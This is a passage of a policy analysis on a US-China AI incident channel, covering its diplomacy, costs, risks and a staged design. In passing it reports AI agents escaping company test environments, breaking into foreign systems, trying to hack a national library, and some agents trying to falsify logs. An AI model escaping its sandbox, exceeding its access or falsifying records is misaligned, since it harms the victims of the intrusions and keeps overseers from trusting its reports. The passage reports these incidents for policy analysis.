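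That promise would be a very basic notification mechanism, and it might work well between specialists who knew each other. But without a duty desk or a trigger, it would depend on the right person being awake and deciding to call.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, wants the talks to also produce agreements that place some limits on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. Such limits could prevent incidents that governments could otherwise only explain to each other afterwards through a channel. But if negotiators tied the limits to the channel, either government could hold up the channel until it got the limits it wanted. After the September summit, McGuire said its modest results might be close to the most the relationship could support, VOA reports.

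Some people would include more countries. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, published by GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, lists incident reporting as one of several compatible tools that governments could adopt without first negotiating a comprehensive treaty. The others are a shared list of the gravest risks, a threshold based on computing power, and testing before release.

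An American AI agent has already been inside an Australian government website, so Australia has a good claim to a warning too. A fast-spreading agent could use servers in many countries, and a bilateral channel would leave most of them out. But every new member would have to agree to the definitions, and would learn about weaknesses that the sender might prefer to share with as few governments as possible. As a compromise, Elmgren and Koh propose starting with two countries and leaving room for others.

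The IAPS design comes closest to having everything a channel needs once an incident is under way. MacCarthy and Schonander's exchange would be easier to start and would train many of the people the IAPS channel needs. The US and China have so far announced elements of both.

### From Geneva to the September agreement

The first official US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly partly because the two countries sent different kinds of officials. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The conversation drifted into politics and trade.

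In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi each declared that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. They made no formal agreement, and neither country made its policy depend on the other's. MacCarthy and Schonander see the announcement as a model for what the new dialogue might produce. They say the two sides negotiated only its timing and context.

MacCarthy and Schonander trace the revival of talks to April 2026, when Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws and that it wouldn't release the model publicly. The company gave selected organisations access to strengthen their defences, but included no Chinese ones and turned down a request from a Chinese think tank. Chinese officials therefore had reason to worry about a model their own experts couldn't examine.

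At the Beijing summit in May, Trump and Xi agreed to launch a dialogue on AI between their governments, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said in Global Times' *Chinese, US leaders agree to launch intergovernmental AI dialogue*. Bessent described a narrower aim, a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. He expected discussions to begin within four to eight weeks, but the first formal session took about four months to convene.

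On 20 September, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met a team led by the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng for trade talks at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that the two sides had held their first AI session by the time the talks ended on 23 September.

In an account published late on 25 September, the White House said the two countries would have a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on "risks and benefits related to SI" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

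The Chinese version is just as short. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two sides had agreed "to establish a communication channel for AI-related incidents". The explanation from China's commerce ministry has one sentence about the channel, 双方同意建立人工智能事件的沟通渠道 ("The two sides agreed to establish a communication channel for AI incidents").

The US and China give different accounts of whether they agreed on a name for the technology. The White House said both sides would call it "super intelligence", but China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports. The ministry may just have been polite towards Trump, but the difference could cause trouble when officials define which incidents should trigger use of the channel. An American official might take "SI incident" to cover only the most advanced models, while a Chinese official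 might take "AI incident" to include a fairly simple drone.

Wei and Heim list seven choices that the designers of an incident reporting system have to make, including which incidents count, who sends and receives reports, how to enforce reporting and what happens afterwards. The September texts only partly settle who sends and receives reports, since they identify the two governments but not the offices responsible. They leave the other six choices open.

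### A channel inside the trade talks

According to the commerce ministry, Bessent and He lead the dialogue under the two countries' existing mechanism for economic and trade talks. This is the most important detail the governments have made public. It matches the IAPS preference for civilians, but differs from the suggestion that the State Department and China's foreign ministry should lead.

This arrangement has some advantages. Bessent and He already meet often, and both can reach their leaders quickly. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander mentioned a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, one of its most senior party officials, and feared that his presence would make the first meeting too political. He Lifeng is also a politician, but he is used to negotiating details with Americans. Neither he nor Bessent is an AI specialist, so much depends on whom they bring.

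An argument about trade could stop the AI talks. MacCarthy and Schonander wanted export controls kept separate from the dialogue, but the officials who lead it also negotiate over trade. The current trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027. In November, the United States imposed new limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, and China's commerce ministry said that they violated the two leaders' understandings and warned of countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. China still extended its pause on export curbs for some critical minerals on 24 November, and the truce has survived the dispute so far.

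Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, was more hopeful after the summit. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), he said the emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability last. If regular staff take over the channel, it may depend less on whether Bessent and He get along.

### What has happened since September

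Bessent gave the fullest official description on 10 November, at a New York gala of the National Committee on US-China Relations, an American non-profit. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he said the two countries were establishing a direct channel so that either could promptly warn the other about serious AI incidents. He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, much as MacCarthy and Schonander had recommended.

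On the same day, reporters asked Rubio whether the two governments had seriously discussed AI safeguards. He said they had talked at a technical level but had nothing to announce, and called the subject "still a work in progress", according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). This is consistent with Bessent's account, since Bessent was describing an unfinished channel, but the details clearly weren't ready to publish seven weeks after the agreement. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still didn't identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

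Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions", according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. He added that AI should not authorise major military operations by itself.

This goes well beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it has weaker support. VOA reports that no written statement after the talks mentioned the agreement. According to the Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* from Centrum.cz, China's foreign ministry said the two countries should keep AI under human control but didn't mention limits on military systems. Washington also hasn't explained how much human involvement is enough. In the wargame with the misfiring destroyer, the president had approved the system that later fired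 on the boats. If one approval in advance counts as involvement, the understanding would have allowed the shooting.

On 24 November, Gilad Abiri (2026) wrote in the Chinese business publication Caixin that the US-China channel was a good first step, but pointed out that incident notices help only after something has gone wrong. He wants the next talks to cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

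UDN reported that the two sides had confirmed the next round for 27 November and that their teams had been meeting in person and online to settle the agenda and participants. By early December, there were no reports that the round had taken place, been postponed, or settled anything about the channel. Officials may have met without announcing it, so the lack of reports doesn't prove that the talks have stalled.

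The table shows what was known about each part of the channel in early December 2026. "Public" means both governments have confirmed it, and "reported" means it comes from one government's account.

| Part | Status | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement to have a channel | Public | Both governments announced it in September, without a starting date |
| Trigger | Reported | Washington proposed incidents that threaten national security; no agreed version has appeared |
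| Contacts on duty | Unknown | Bessent and He lead the dialogue, but neither government has named an office to answer messages |
| Technical staff | Unknown | Rubio mentioned technical-level talks, but not who would work on the channel |
| Message template | Unknown | Neither government has described what a notice would contain |
| Authentication | Unknown | Nothing announced |
| Receipts | Unknown | Nothing announced |
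| Regular tests | Unknown | Nothing announced |
| Review afterwards | Unknown | The dialogue could do this, but neither government has said that it will |
| Text or voice | Unknown | Journalists call it a hotline, which doesn't settle the question |

The governments may have settled more than they have published, and they have good reason to keep some details secret, such as how they authenticate messages. A trigger is harder to keep secret, because companies such as OpenAI would have to know which events to report quickly. The next obvious occasion for an announcement is the G20 summit in Florida in December, where Trump and Xi are due to meet again.

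## What does a channel cost, and could it do harm?

A staffed channel for AI incidents would probably cost the United States between $2 million and $10 million a year, which is very little for a national government. The larger concern is that a channel could encourage risk-taking, help a liar, give away secrets, or make leaders feel safer than they are.

### Staffing the desk

The closest comparison is the American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which was exchanging notices with more than 55 governments by 2012, according to the State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)* (2012). The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Bureau of Verification and Compliance* (2004) describes an office with three managers, officers who kept watch day and night and could translate incoming notices, and other staff who handled training and maintenance and helped at busy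 times.

A year has 8,760 hours, and one employee works about 1,750 of them after leave and training, so filling one seat around the clock takes five people. Suppose an AI channel had two seats, for a Mandarin-speaking duty officer and a technical specialist. With three managers and five people to run exercises and reviews, it would need 18 staff. At $250,000 each, including benefits and office space, they would cost $4.5 million a year. Secure equipment, a backup site and travel might add $2–5 million.

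A cheaper version would add one Mandarin speaker to each of the Center's existing shifts and keep AI specialists on call, for perhaps $2 million. A bill in the US House of Representatives would make this easier. It would establish the Center in law as a 24-hour office that translates notices and advises on new agreements, according to Congress Docket's *To establish a National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center*. It would also require Mandarin coverage, according to the summary on Congress.wiki.

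These estimates are rough, because the description of the Center's staff is more than 20 years old and the salaries and the number of seats are guesses. But even $30 million would be about 0.05% of the $58.8 billion that the State Department's *Congressional Budget Justification* (2024) requested for American diplomacy and foreign aid. The full desk would cost less than the $25 million a year that a reliable channel was worth in the earlier invented example, but more than the $5 million for an unreliable one.

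Staffing a channel may be harder than funding it. The 2004 inspectors reported that two of the Center's most experienced watch officers had just left for better jobs, and that others often quit with two weeks' notice once they had little chance of promotion. Diplomats usually stayed for one year, after a year of Russian lessons, so the government paid two years' salary for one year's work. AI specialists would be even harder to keep, because companies can pay them far more.

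Governments also have to keep maintaining a channel after they lose interest in it. By 2004 the State Department had moved the Center between bureaus three times, the last time mainly to make a new bureau bigger. About a decade later, when the Center was more than 25 years old, the department's Office of Inspector General's *Inspection of the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification, and Compliance* recommended a fully working backup site for the Center's links, along with yearly tests of a contingency plan.

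The standing dialogue that Godek and Elmgren propose would add a coordinating group and several subgroups. If five subgroups, each with eight American officials, met twice a year, and each meeting took every official two weeks including preparation, the work would total 160 weeks a year, or about three and a half full-time jobs. This would cost under $1 million a year, although many of those weeks would come from the few officials who understand advanced AI.

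### More risk-taking

A commander who expects a message to clear up any accident may send armed drones closer to a rival's ships. Beijing suspects Washington of this moral hazard, and Chinese commanders could be just as prone to it.

A small increase in risk-taking would cancel out the benefit of a weak channel. The channel in the earlier invented example would prevent only 5% of crises (a 25% chance that a message works, times a 20-point increase in the chance that it arrives in time). If it also led to about 5% more destabilizing incidents, there would be as many crises as before, and more accidents. If a channel prevented half of all crises, incidents would have to double to cancel out its benefit.

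However, a commander who knew that the channel prevented only 5% of crises would have little reason to take more risks because of it. Moral hazard is therefore most dangerous when officials overestimate how well a channel works.

The best-known evidence comes from road safety. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously, which cancelled out the lives saved. Later studies of seat belt laws mostly found that the laws save lives and have little effect on how people drive.

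Drivers' behavior is a poor guide to how governments behave, though. Political scientists have long argued that nuclear-armed rivals feel freer to start small fights because both expect to avoid a large war. Statistical studies disagree about whether this happens, and a nuclear arsenal is much stronger protection than a duty desk. The hotline studies don't settle the question either. Simon and Simon examined what leaders wrote to each other during crises, and those messages can't show whether having the line had made the leaders bolder beforehand.

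We can only guess the size of the effect, but it is probably small for AI companies, whose agents caused the known break-ins. A company deciding how to test an agent thinks about deadlines, lawsuits and competitors, and is unlikely to loosen its safeguards because two governments have opened a duty desk. Military commanders are a more serious worry. Governments could reduce the temptation by agreeing that sending a notice doesn't excuse anyone from paying for the damage, and by using the reviews after each incident to identify units that repeatedly cause them.

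### Lies and honest mistakes

In 1962 the Soviet Union used a private channel to help hide the missiles it was sending to Cuba. Georgi Bolshakov, a Soviet intelligence officer in Washington, carried messages to Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, and assured him that the weapons were defensive. Bolshakov may have believed this. After American spy planes photographed the missiles, the Kennedys stopped trusting Bolshakov.

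An attacker could similarly use an AI channel to describe a deliberate break-in as an accident so that the victim wouldn't retaliate. The attacker could also promise to switch off its agent within six hours, hoping the victim would leave the agent alone until then.

The best protection against false messages is to let a message delay retaliation but never defence. If Washington says that an agent is inside a Chinese electricity company by accident, the company should still cut it off immediately. This does no harm if the message is true, and a false message gains the attacker no extra time. The rule is less useful when a government can't easily separate defence from retaliation. For example, a government that thinks missiles are on their way may fear losing its own before it can fire them, and a false message could then be disastrous.

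Attackers can lie through a crisis channel, as they can through embassies and at press conferences. The channel adds to the danger only if officials trust its messages more than those statements, and one exposed lie would probably end that extra trust.

Honest senders can also pass on false information. Suppose American officials sent logs to Beijing without knowing that an AI agent had falsified them, as VOA reports the Hugging Face agents tried to do. Chinese engineers might find that the logs didn't match their own records and conclude that Washington had forged them. Senders should therefore state where each fact came from and whether anyone has checked it.

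### Lost secrets

A useful warning usually contains something the sender would rather keep to itself. In *International AI safety dialogues*, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) consider a similar problem in unofficial meetings between American and Chinese experts. They worry that participants might pass on insights about building more powerful AI, which could speed up the most advanced work and leave less time to make it safe, or spread dangerous know-how. Institutions that feared such leaks might also refuse to send anyone. The three recommend setting rules against sharing technical specifics, choosing participants who will respect those rules, and focusing on conceptual questions.

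That is good advice for a standing dialogue, but an emergency notice is nearly useless without specifics. Some specifics are much less sensitive than others. The internet address an agent uses today may be out of date next week. A flaw in software that American banks also use remains dangerous until the banks repair it. The methods a company used to train its agent could help a rival for years, and victims don't need them to stop the agent. Officials could agree beforehand to share addresses at once, share flaws as soon as a repair exists, and keep training methods out of the channel.

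Even asking a question can reveal a secret. If Chinese officials ask American officials about an intruder, the Americans learn that China has noticed it. That knowledge would be very useful to American spies if the intruder were theirs.

The office that handles the messages would also be worth spying on. Congress.wiki's summary of the House bill warns that putting all notices in one place could create an attractive target. Someone who stole an AI incident desk's files would have a list of the weaknesses both countries had reported.

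Leaving out sensitive facts also makes a message less convincing. However the channel is designed, the sender has to weigh that loss against the value of keeping those facts secret.

### The channel as a bargaining chip

Either government could demand something in return for opening the channel, or threaten to close it. China's record of suspending talks makes this an obvious worry in Washington, but American officials may be tempted to do the same. MacCarthy and Schonander warn the United States against using the AI talks to make China restrict open models. Nearly all of China's models are open, and Beijing would see such pressure as a hidden attempt to hold back its industry. China might ask for access to the strongest American models, and MacCarthy and Schonander want that kept off the agenda too.

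The two sides have plenty to bargain over. Besides the new American chip limits, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists an unfinished tariff deal among the threats to relations after the November summit. Some supporters of tighter export controls want them left out of the safety talks, including McGuire, the former National Security Council official whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote. Keeping the subjects apart will be difficult while the same two officials lead both the AI dialogue and the trade negotiations.

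If one side suspended the channel, the other would be mostly back where it was before the channel existed, except that it would have learned to expect messages and might read more into silence. The governments could agree to announce any suspension and to keep the duty desks open when the meetings stop. Either government could break these promises, but an announced suspension is less alarming than an unexplained one.

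Freeman and McFarland suggest that the United States appoint a nonpartisan coordinator, attached to the National Security Council, who would stay in the job when presidents change. This could preserve personal contacts on the American side, though it wouldn't stop Beijing from refusing a call. It would also help if neither government made concessions for the channel, because a government that has won one concession for opening a line will probably ask for another to keep it open.

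### Warnings that turn out to be wrong

Serious incidents are rare, so even a fairly accurate system would produce mostly false warnings. Suppose that American companies report 1,000 strange events a year and that 10 of them are dangerous to China. If officials recognise 90% of the dangerous events but also mistake 5% of the harmless ones for dangerous, they will send about 59 notices, only nine of them about dangerous events. The Chinese desk might soon stop taking the notices seriously.

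A false warning could also raise tension directly. If Washington said that an American AI agent might be in the Chinese power grid, Chinese engineers would search for it. They might instead find a tool that American spies had planted years before.

Early facts are often uncertain, so an early notice between governments could blame the wrong company. Transluce, for example, couldn't confidently tell Canada whose agents had tried to hack its national library.

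A vague trigger would make false warnings more common. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asks in *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* (The Straits Times) whether an "incident" includes a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. Markets often fall sharply, and investigators can take months to work out what part AI played.

The best remedy is a high threshold. Elmgren and Koh, for example, limit the channel to large-scale emergencies. If a stricter test caught 80% of the dangerous events and misjudged only 0.5% of the harmless ones, the Americans would send about 13 notices a year and eight would be right, but they would miss two real dangers instead of one. Governments could reduce that trade-off by putting doubtful cases in a routine weekly message and saving urgent notices for the worst ones. They would also need an easy way to withdraw a warning, so that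 officials correct mistakes quickly.

### An agreement in place of prevention

Leaders can quickly announce a channel and give the impression that they have dealt with the danger. The public may then put less pressure on them to prevent incidents or limit AI.

History partly supports this fear. Five months after the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, governments adopted a convention on notifying each other of nuclear accidents. They didn't adopt a general convention on the safety of nuclear power plants until 1994. But the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months after the 1963 hotline agreement, and the first American-Soviet limits on strategic weapons came eight months after the Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971. These cases show that governments can still be willing to accept limits after agreeing to a channel, though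 they don't show that the easier agreement caused or delayed the harder one.

There is also no stronger agreement ready to be signed. Kyle Chan of Brookings told reporters in November that an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future, The Straits Times reports. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* says the two governments should use their AI dialogue to discuss the pace of the most advanced development as well as to define urgent safety concerns. On that view, the talks that produce a channel are also the best available place to discuss limits.

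Officials inside government may be more easily misled than the public. Someone might approve a risky drone patrol believing that the new channel covers accidents at sea, although the IAPS design leaves those to the military lines. Regular tests would help, because an official who knows that the last practice message took nine hours to reach anyone in authority is unlikely to rely on the channel.

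### Which problems a careful design can reduce

Elmgren and Koh want the channel to be narrow, voluntary and civilian. Those features reduce some of the dangers but make a few worse.

| Danger | What the design improves | What remains or gets worse |
|---|---|---|
| Moral hazard | Military crews get no new protection | Officials may overrate the channel |
| Deception | Nobody has to stand down because of a message | An attacker can still call its attack an accident |
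| Lost secrets | The sender chooses what to share | A message with nothing sensitive in it may convince nobody |
| Leverage | There is less to bargain over, and protests over military matters may affect it less | Either side can still close it |
| False alarms | Fewer kinds of event qualify | Each side may apply its own threshold |
| False reassurance | A modest channel is harder to present as a solution | It is also easier to sign in place of something more demanding |

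Deception and lost secrets are the hardest problems to fix, because they come from sending useful information to a rival. Careful staff can limit both but can't eliminate them. False alarms and moral hazard depend much more on choices the governments haven't yet announced, such as the trigger and the tests. Leverage is probably a bigger danger in the actual US-China channel than in the IAPS design, because the governments have placed the actual channel inside their trade talks.

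### Other uses of the same effort

The channel in our hypothetical example prevented 5% of crises. Better testing that stopped 5% of destabilizing incidents would prevent as many crises, and would also prevent the harm those incidents cause. At least eight of the nine confirmed break-ins by AI agents happened during companies' own tests, so better isolation of test environments could have prevented most of them. Companies would pay for much of that work, and a government can require it without a rival's agreement.

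Stronger cyber defences also work without a rival's help. They protect a power grid equally well from a runaway agent, a criminal and a foreign spy, whereas a message over a crisis channel helps mainly when the intrusion is an accident. But defences don't show who was behind an attack that gets through.

Keeping people in charge of weapons protects against the fastest disasters better than a channel does, and it requires little money. But a ship that waits for an officer's approval will fire later than one that doesn't, and a navy may refuse to accept that delay unless its rival does too.

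Cutting the channel would do little to pay for cyber defence or AI testing. CISA, the US government's civilian cyber defence agency, has had a budget of between two and three billion dollars in recent years, so another $10 million would add less than half a per cent. The same sum would matter more for testing, since Congress set aside up to $10 million in 2024 for the institute that later became CAISI. But nobody has proposed taking the channel's money from CAISI, and the Treasury has enough for both.

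The competition for experts' time is more serious. Asia Society names nine American bodies that each hold part of the relevant expertise, from CAISI to the Treasury and the National Security Agency, and says several are competing to lead. If a testing team of 50 specialists lends five to a duty desk, it loses a tenth of its capacity. Senior officials' time is also limited, so an hour Bessent and He spend on message templates leaves them less time to address human control of weapons.

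But the same meetings can serve both purposes. The technical exchange that MacCarthy and Schonander propose could cover how to keep models inside safe environments, a skill that would have prevented most of the known escapes. Reviews of real incidents would also give testers better examples to work from. If diplomats keep watch at the desk, including overnight, and CAISI's specialists take turns on call, the specialists can spend nearly all their working hours preventing incidents.

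## Why not wait until after the first crisis?

Waiting makes sense only if governments would learn something from the first crisis that they couldn't learn more easily another way, and if they could then build a channel quickly. The United States and the Soviet Union did so after the Cuban missile crisis, but the United States and China have usually taken years to build theirs.

### The case for waiting

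American and Soviet officials had years to set up a hotline before they needed one. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, dates the first relevant talks to 1954. By early 1962 both governments had submitted draft disarmament treaties that provided for rapid communication between heads of state. But officials in the State Department, the US military and the Kremlin had objected to a direct line, and nobody built it.

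The Cuban missile crisis changed their minds that October. Miller records that the United States proposed a hotline on 12 December and the Soviet Union accepted on 5 April 1963. The two governments signed the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) on 20 June, about eight months after the crisis. The convention on nuclear accidents came even sooner, five months after Chernobyl.

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) explain that a shock can work fast because it makes inaction harder to defend, leaves less time to argue and weakens the people who could block a decision. They think binding international rules on AI are close to impossible without such a shock, because the US government sees no reason to restrain its companies by treaty and the Chinese government can't let outsiders inspect its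 models.

Governments also learn from a crisis what information a channel needs to carry. When Ruhl proposed an AI hotline in June 2024, he suggested that each country might use it to give notice of major training runs, which American companies then had to report under a 2023 executive order. President Trump revoked that order less than eight months later. The incidents that alarmed governments in 2026 came from agents breaking out of tests, and notices about training runs would have done little to explain them.

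Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that governments change their views of AI faster than they can negotiate. The EU's AI Act began as technical regulation of a fairly obscure subject. Once AI became politically important, ministers and heads of government took over, reopened the compromises their advisers had reached, and almost let the law fail. Something similar could happen to the US-China channel. Trade officials are negotiating it now, and if the first crisis involves a drone, generals may not trust what those officials agreed.

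Early channels can also disappear before anyone needs them. According to Asia Society, the AI channel that the US and China began in Geneva in 2024 did not continue under the next American president. CISS says the two governments then went more than two years without an official conversation about AI.

Leaders can also improvise a faster channel during a crisis. In the Cuban missile crisis, official messages typically took six hours to arrive, so Nikita Khrushchev had his final letter read on Radio Moscow to save time. Kennedy heard it, and the crisis ended.

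### How long channels take to build

Both of the fast examples built on earlier work. The negotiators of 1963 already had the disarmament drafts, and the International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on reporting accidents that cross borders in 1985, the year before Chernobyl. The American and Chinese governments have mostly been slower.

| Channel | What started it | Agreement | Time taken |
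|---|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet hotline | Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | June 1963 | 8 months |
| Nuclear accident convention | Chernobyl, April 1986 | September 1986 | 5 months |
| US-China leaders' line | Taiwan Strait crisis, March 1996 | April 1998 | 2 years |
| Defense Telephone Link (DTL) | American proposal, early 2000s | February 2008 | Roughly 4 to 8 years |
| US-China AI incident channel | Beijing summit, May 2026 | September 2026 | 4 months, with the details unsettled |

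The DTL is the most worrying precedent for waiting. After the Belgrade bombing and the Hainan collision, both governments knew how badly they communicated, but they still needed years to agree on a telephone line. Freeman and McFarland find that China regularly opens negotiations about crisis communication after a crisis, so a shock does help to start talks, but it doesn't reliably lead to an agreement.

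A link may also take a long time to start working after governments agree to it. The 1963 hotline between the United States and the Soviet Union went into service about ten weeks after the signing, but it used ordinary telegraph equipment. The two governments agreed to add satellite links in September 1971, and these didn't start working until January 1978, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

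The AI channel is the fastest US-China agreement in the table, and it was reached without a catastrophe. In March 2026 Wilkinson and colleagues wrote that rivalry between the two countries had stalled talks on global AI governance. Six months later Trump and Xi agreed to set up the channel. Claude Mythos and the Hugging Face break-in may have served as small shocks, but a channel also requires much less of a government than a treaty does. The Straits Times reports that Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails at the same summit where he accepted the alert system.

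So the best arguments for waiting apply mainly to limits on AI. Waiting to build a channel would now mean leaving the September agreement unimplemented.

### The first crisis itself

Governments that wait have to get through the first crisis without a channel. The examples from 1962 and 1986 make waiting look safer than it is, because in both cases the governments survived and could sign agreements afterwards. Improvising also worked in 1962 partly because the leaders had 13 days, whereas an AI agent inside a power grid might leave governments a few hours to respond.

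Not every crisis would bring rivals together. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that cooperation is most likely after crises that hurt all the major powers alike, as the financial crisis of 2007–08 did. Every large economy then had failing banks, and officials understood fairly well how the trouble was spreading. COVID-19 also hurt everyone, but arguments about where the virus came from divided governments. If an American drone killed Chinese sailors, only China would be hurt, and it would have the United States to blame. Beijing might demand compensation and a change in American patrols long before it was willing to discuss a message template.

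The people on duty would also be strangers, without the habit of talking to each other that Kelly and colleagues recommend. Officials can exchange telephone numbers in an afternoon, but they need longer to build a record of accurate messages.

Relations between the United States and China may also be worse by then. Singer (2026), a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, wrote in May that there would never be a good time for AI diplomacy between the two countries, but that 2026 was much better than 2024. Trump and Xi have since met three times. In November, Xi broke with long custom to welcome Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, according to *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* in The Straits Times. In the same article, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, warned that "things could get worse" as Washington tightened its controls on chips.

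The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump told Xi they would never have a problem as long as the two of them were in charge, but Trump has about two years left in office.

Friendly relations now don't guarantee that anyone will answer a call later. The two governments negotiated the DTL too, and China refused the call in 2023. But some of what they could agree on while relations are good would remain useful if relations worsened. If China suspended the talks in 2028, both sides would still have the agreed definitions and officials who knew how the other side interprets them.

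### A break-even example

Every figure in this example is invented, and only the method matters. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a serious AI-related crisis between great powers, and a 5% chance that such a crisis causes a trillion-dollar loss. The expected loss is then

1% × 5% × $1 trillion = $500 million a year

If a channel cuts the second probability by a twentieth, from 5% to 4.75%, it saves a twentieth of that sum, or $25 million a year.

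A disaster could plausibly cost a trillion dollars, though a war between the United States and China could cost far more. Wilkinson and colleagues put the worldwide cost of WannaCry, a ransomware attack that infected more than 200,000 computers in one day in 2017, at about $8 billion. They say the financial crisis wiped out more than $2 trillion in asset value.

The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others as they were.

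| Input | Starting value | Changed to | Benefit a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a crisis | 1% | 0.1% | $2.5 million |
| | | 5% | $125 million |
| Chance that it causes the loss | 5% | 1% | $5 million |
| | | 20% | $100 million |
| Size of the loss | $1 trillion | $100 billion | $2.5 million |
| | | $10 trillion | $250 million |
| Cut in the chance of the loss | A twentieth | A hundredth | $5 million |
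| | | A quarter | $125 million |

A desk that costs $10 million a year, the top of the earlier estimate, would pay for itself if the channel cut the chance of the loss by only a fiftieth. With the reduction assumed earlier, it would also break even if a crisis came once every 250 years instead of once a century.

Moral hazard could easily erase this benefit. If commanders took more risks because they had a channel, and the yearly chance of a crisis rose from 1% to about 1.05%, a relative increase of about 5%, the whole $25 million would be lost. A relative increase of only 4% would cut the benefit to $6 million, less than the desk's $10 million cost. Crises are too rare for anyone to detect such a small change in the record, so governments would have to judge it from how their officers behave.

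The benefit is also very uncertain because errors in the estimated chances multiply. If each of the three chances in the example could be three times too high or too low, the benefit could be anything from about $0.9 million to $675 million a year. The channel would waste money at the low end, though not much by a government's standards, while at the high end a year's delay would cost more than running the desk for 60 years.

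### When waiting pays

Option value is the benefit of keeping a decision open until you know more, and it is largest when a mistake would be hard to undo. A government planning a dam has a good reason to wait for a better survey, since it can't move the dam afterwards. There is less reason to wait before agreeing on a message template, since two governments can rewrite it in a few meetings, or at worst a few months.

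Suppose, with more invented figures, that a channel costs $20 million to set up and $10 million a year to run. It brings the full $25 million a year if its design is right and nothing if it is wrong. In two years, officials will know which design is right. If there is a 30% chance that today's design is wrong, the sums for building now are:

- average benefit over the two years: 2 × 70% × $25 million = $35 million
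- running costs over the two years: $20 million
- expected cost of having to set it up again: 30% × $20 million = $6 million

Building now comes out $9 million ahead of waiting. Waiting would be better if the chance of a useless design were above about 43%.

That example favors waiting because the answer has a known arrival date, whereas governments that wait for a crisis don't know when they will learn anything. If the chance of a crisis is 1% a year, the first one comes after 100 years on average. By then, a desk that costs $10 million a year would have cost $1 billion, and its expected benefit in that one crisis would be $2.5 billion (a twentieth of 5% of $1 trillion). More frequent crises would shorten the wait but also make each year without a channel more dangerous.

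Governments can learn a lot without a crisis. The break-ins of 2026 have already shown that a company may not recognise its own agent and that a warning can sit in an inbox without anyone acting on it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that AI mistakes will keep causing deaths until a catastrophic one makes everyone reconsider, but he called for working out the likely scenarios before then.

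Only a real crisis would show whether frightened leaders in Beijing or Washington would use the channel and believe the messages they receive. This is probably the most important unknown about the idea, but it mainly affects how much to spend. It has hardly any bearing on whether the two governments should know whom to call.

### Building in stages

Whatever the next models can do, each government will need a duty officer, a way to prove that a message is real and a way to confirm that it arrived. The trigger for a notice and the technical entries in it will probably need regular changes as AI develops. Governments can therefore start with the parts that are cheap and likely to last, and spend more as they learn.

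| Stage | What the governments set up | What they should learn before going further |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Named contacts, backup contacts and first definitions | Whether anyone answers, and which events the two sides classify differently |
| 2 | A trigger, a template and receipts, tried out on minor incidents | Whether companies' reports arrive in time, and which facts the other side can check |
| 3 | Secure text links, a desk staffed day and night, and joint exercises | Whether a message reaches someone with authority, and how fast |

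These stages are one way to carry out the phased start that Godek and Elmgren recommend.

The first stage is worth having even if the risk turns out to be small. Suppose the full channel costs $10 million a year and provides $25 million in benefits, and the first stage costs $1 million and provides $10 million of those benefits. If the benefits are actually a tenth as large, the first stage still breaks even, but the full channel loses $7.5 million a year.

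The Cold War hotline grew in this way. In his statement of 20 June 1963, Kennedy called it a "limited but practical step forward" and hoped that broader agreements would follow. It began with telegraph and radio circuits. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to add satellite links in 1971, keeping the telegraph line as a backup, and a fax link in 1984, after Reagan proposed it in May 1983. Nobody had to foresee these additions in 1963. The United States and China likewise added video to the DTL in 2015, seven years after they agreed to set it up.

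If governments build a channel in stages, they may stop after the first. They could spend years discussing definitions, or easily present a list of names as a finished channel. Deadlines would help. For example, the two governments could promise to send each other a test notice within six months and to publish whether they did.

The second stage may also have to wait for the domestic reporting rules that Triolo described to VOA, but the two governments can complete the first stage while legislators work on them.

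### Agreements kept in a drawer

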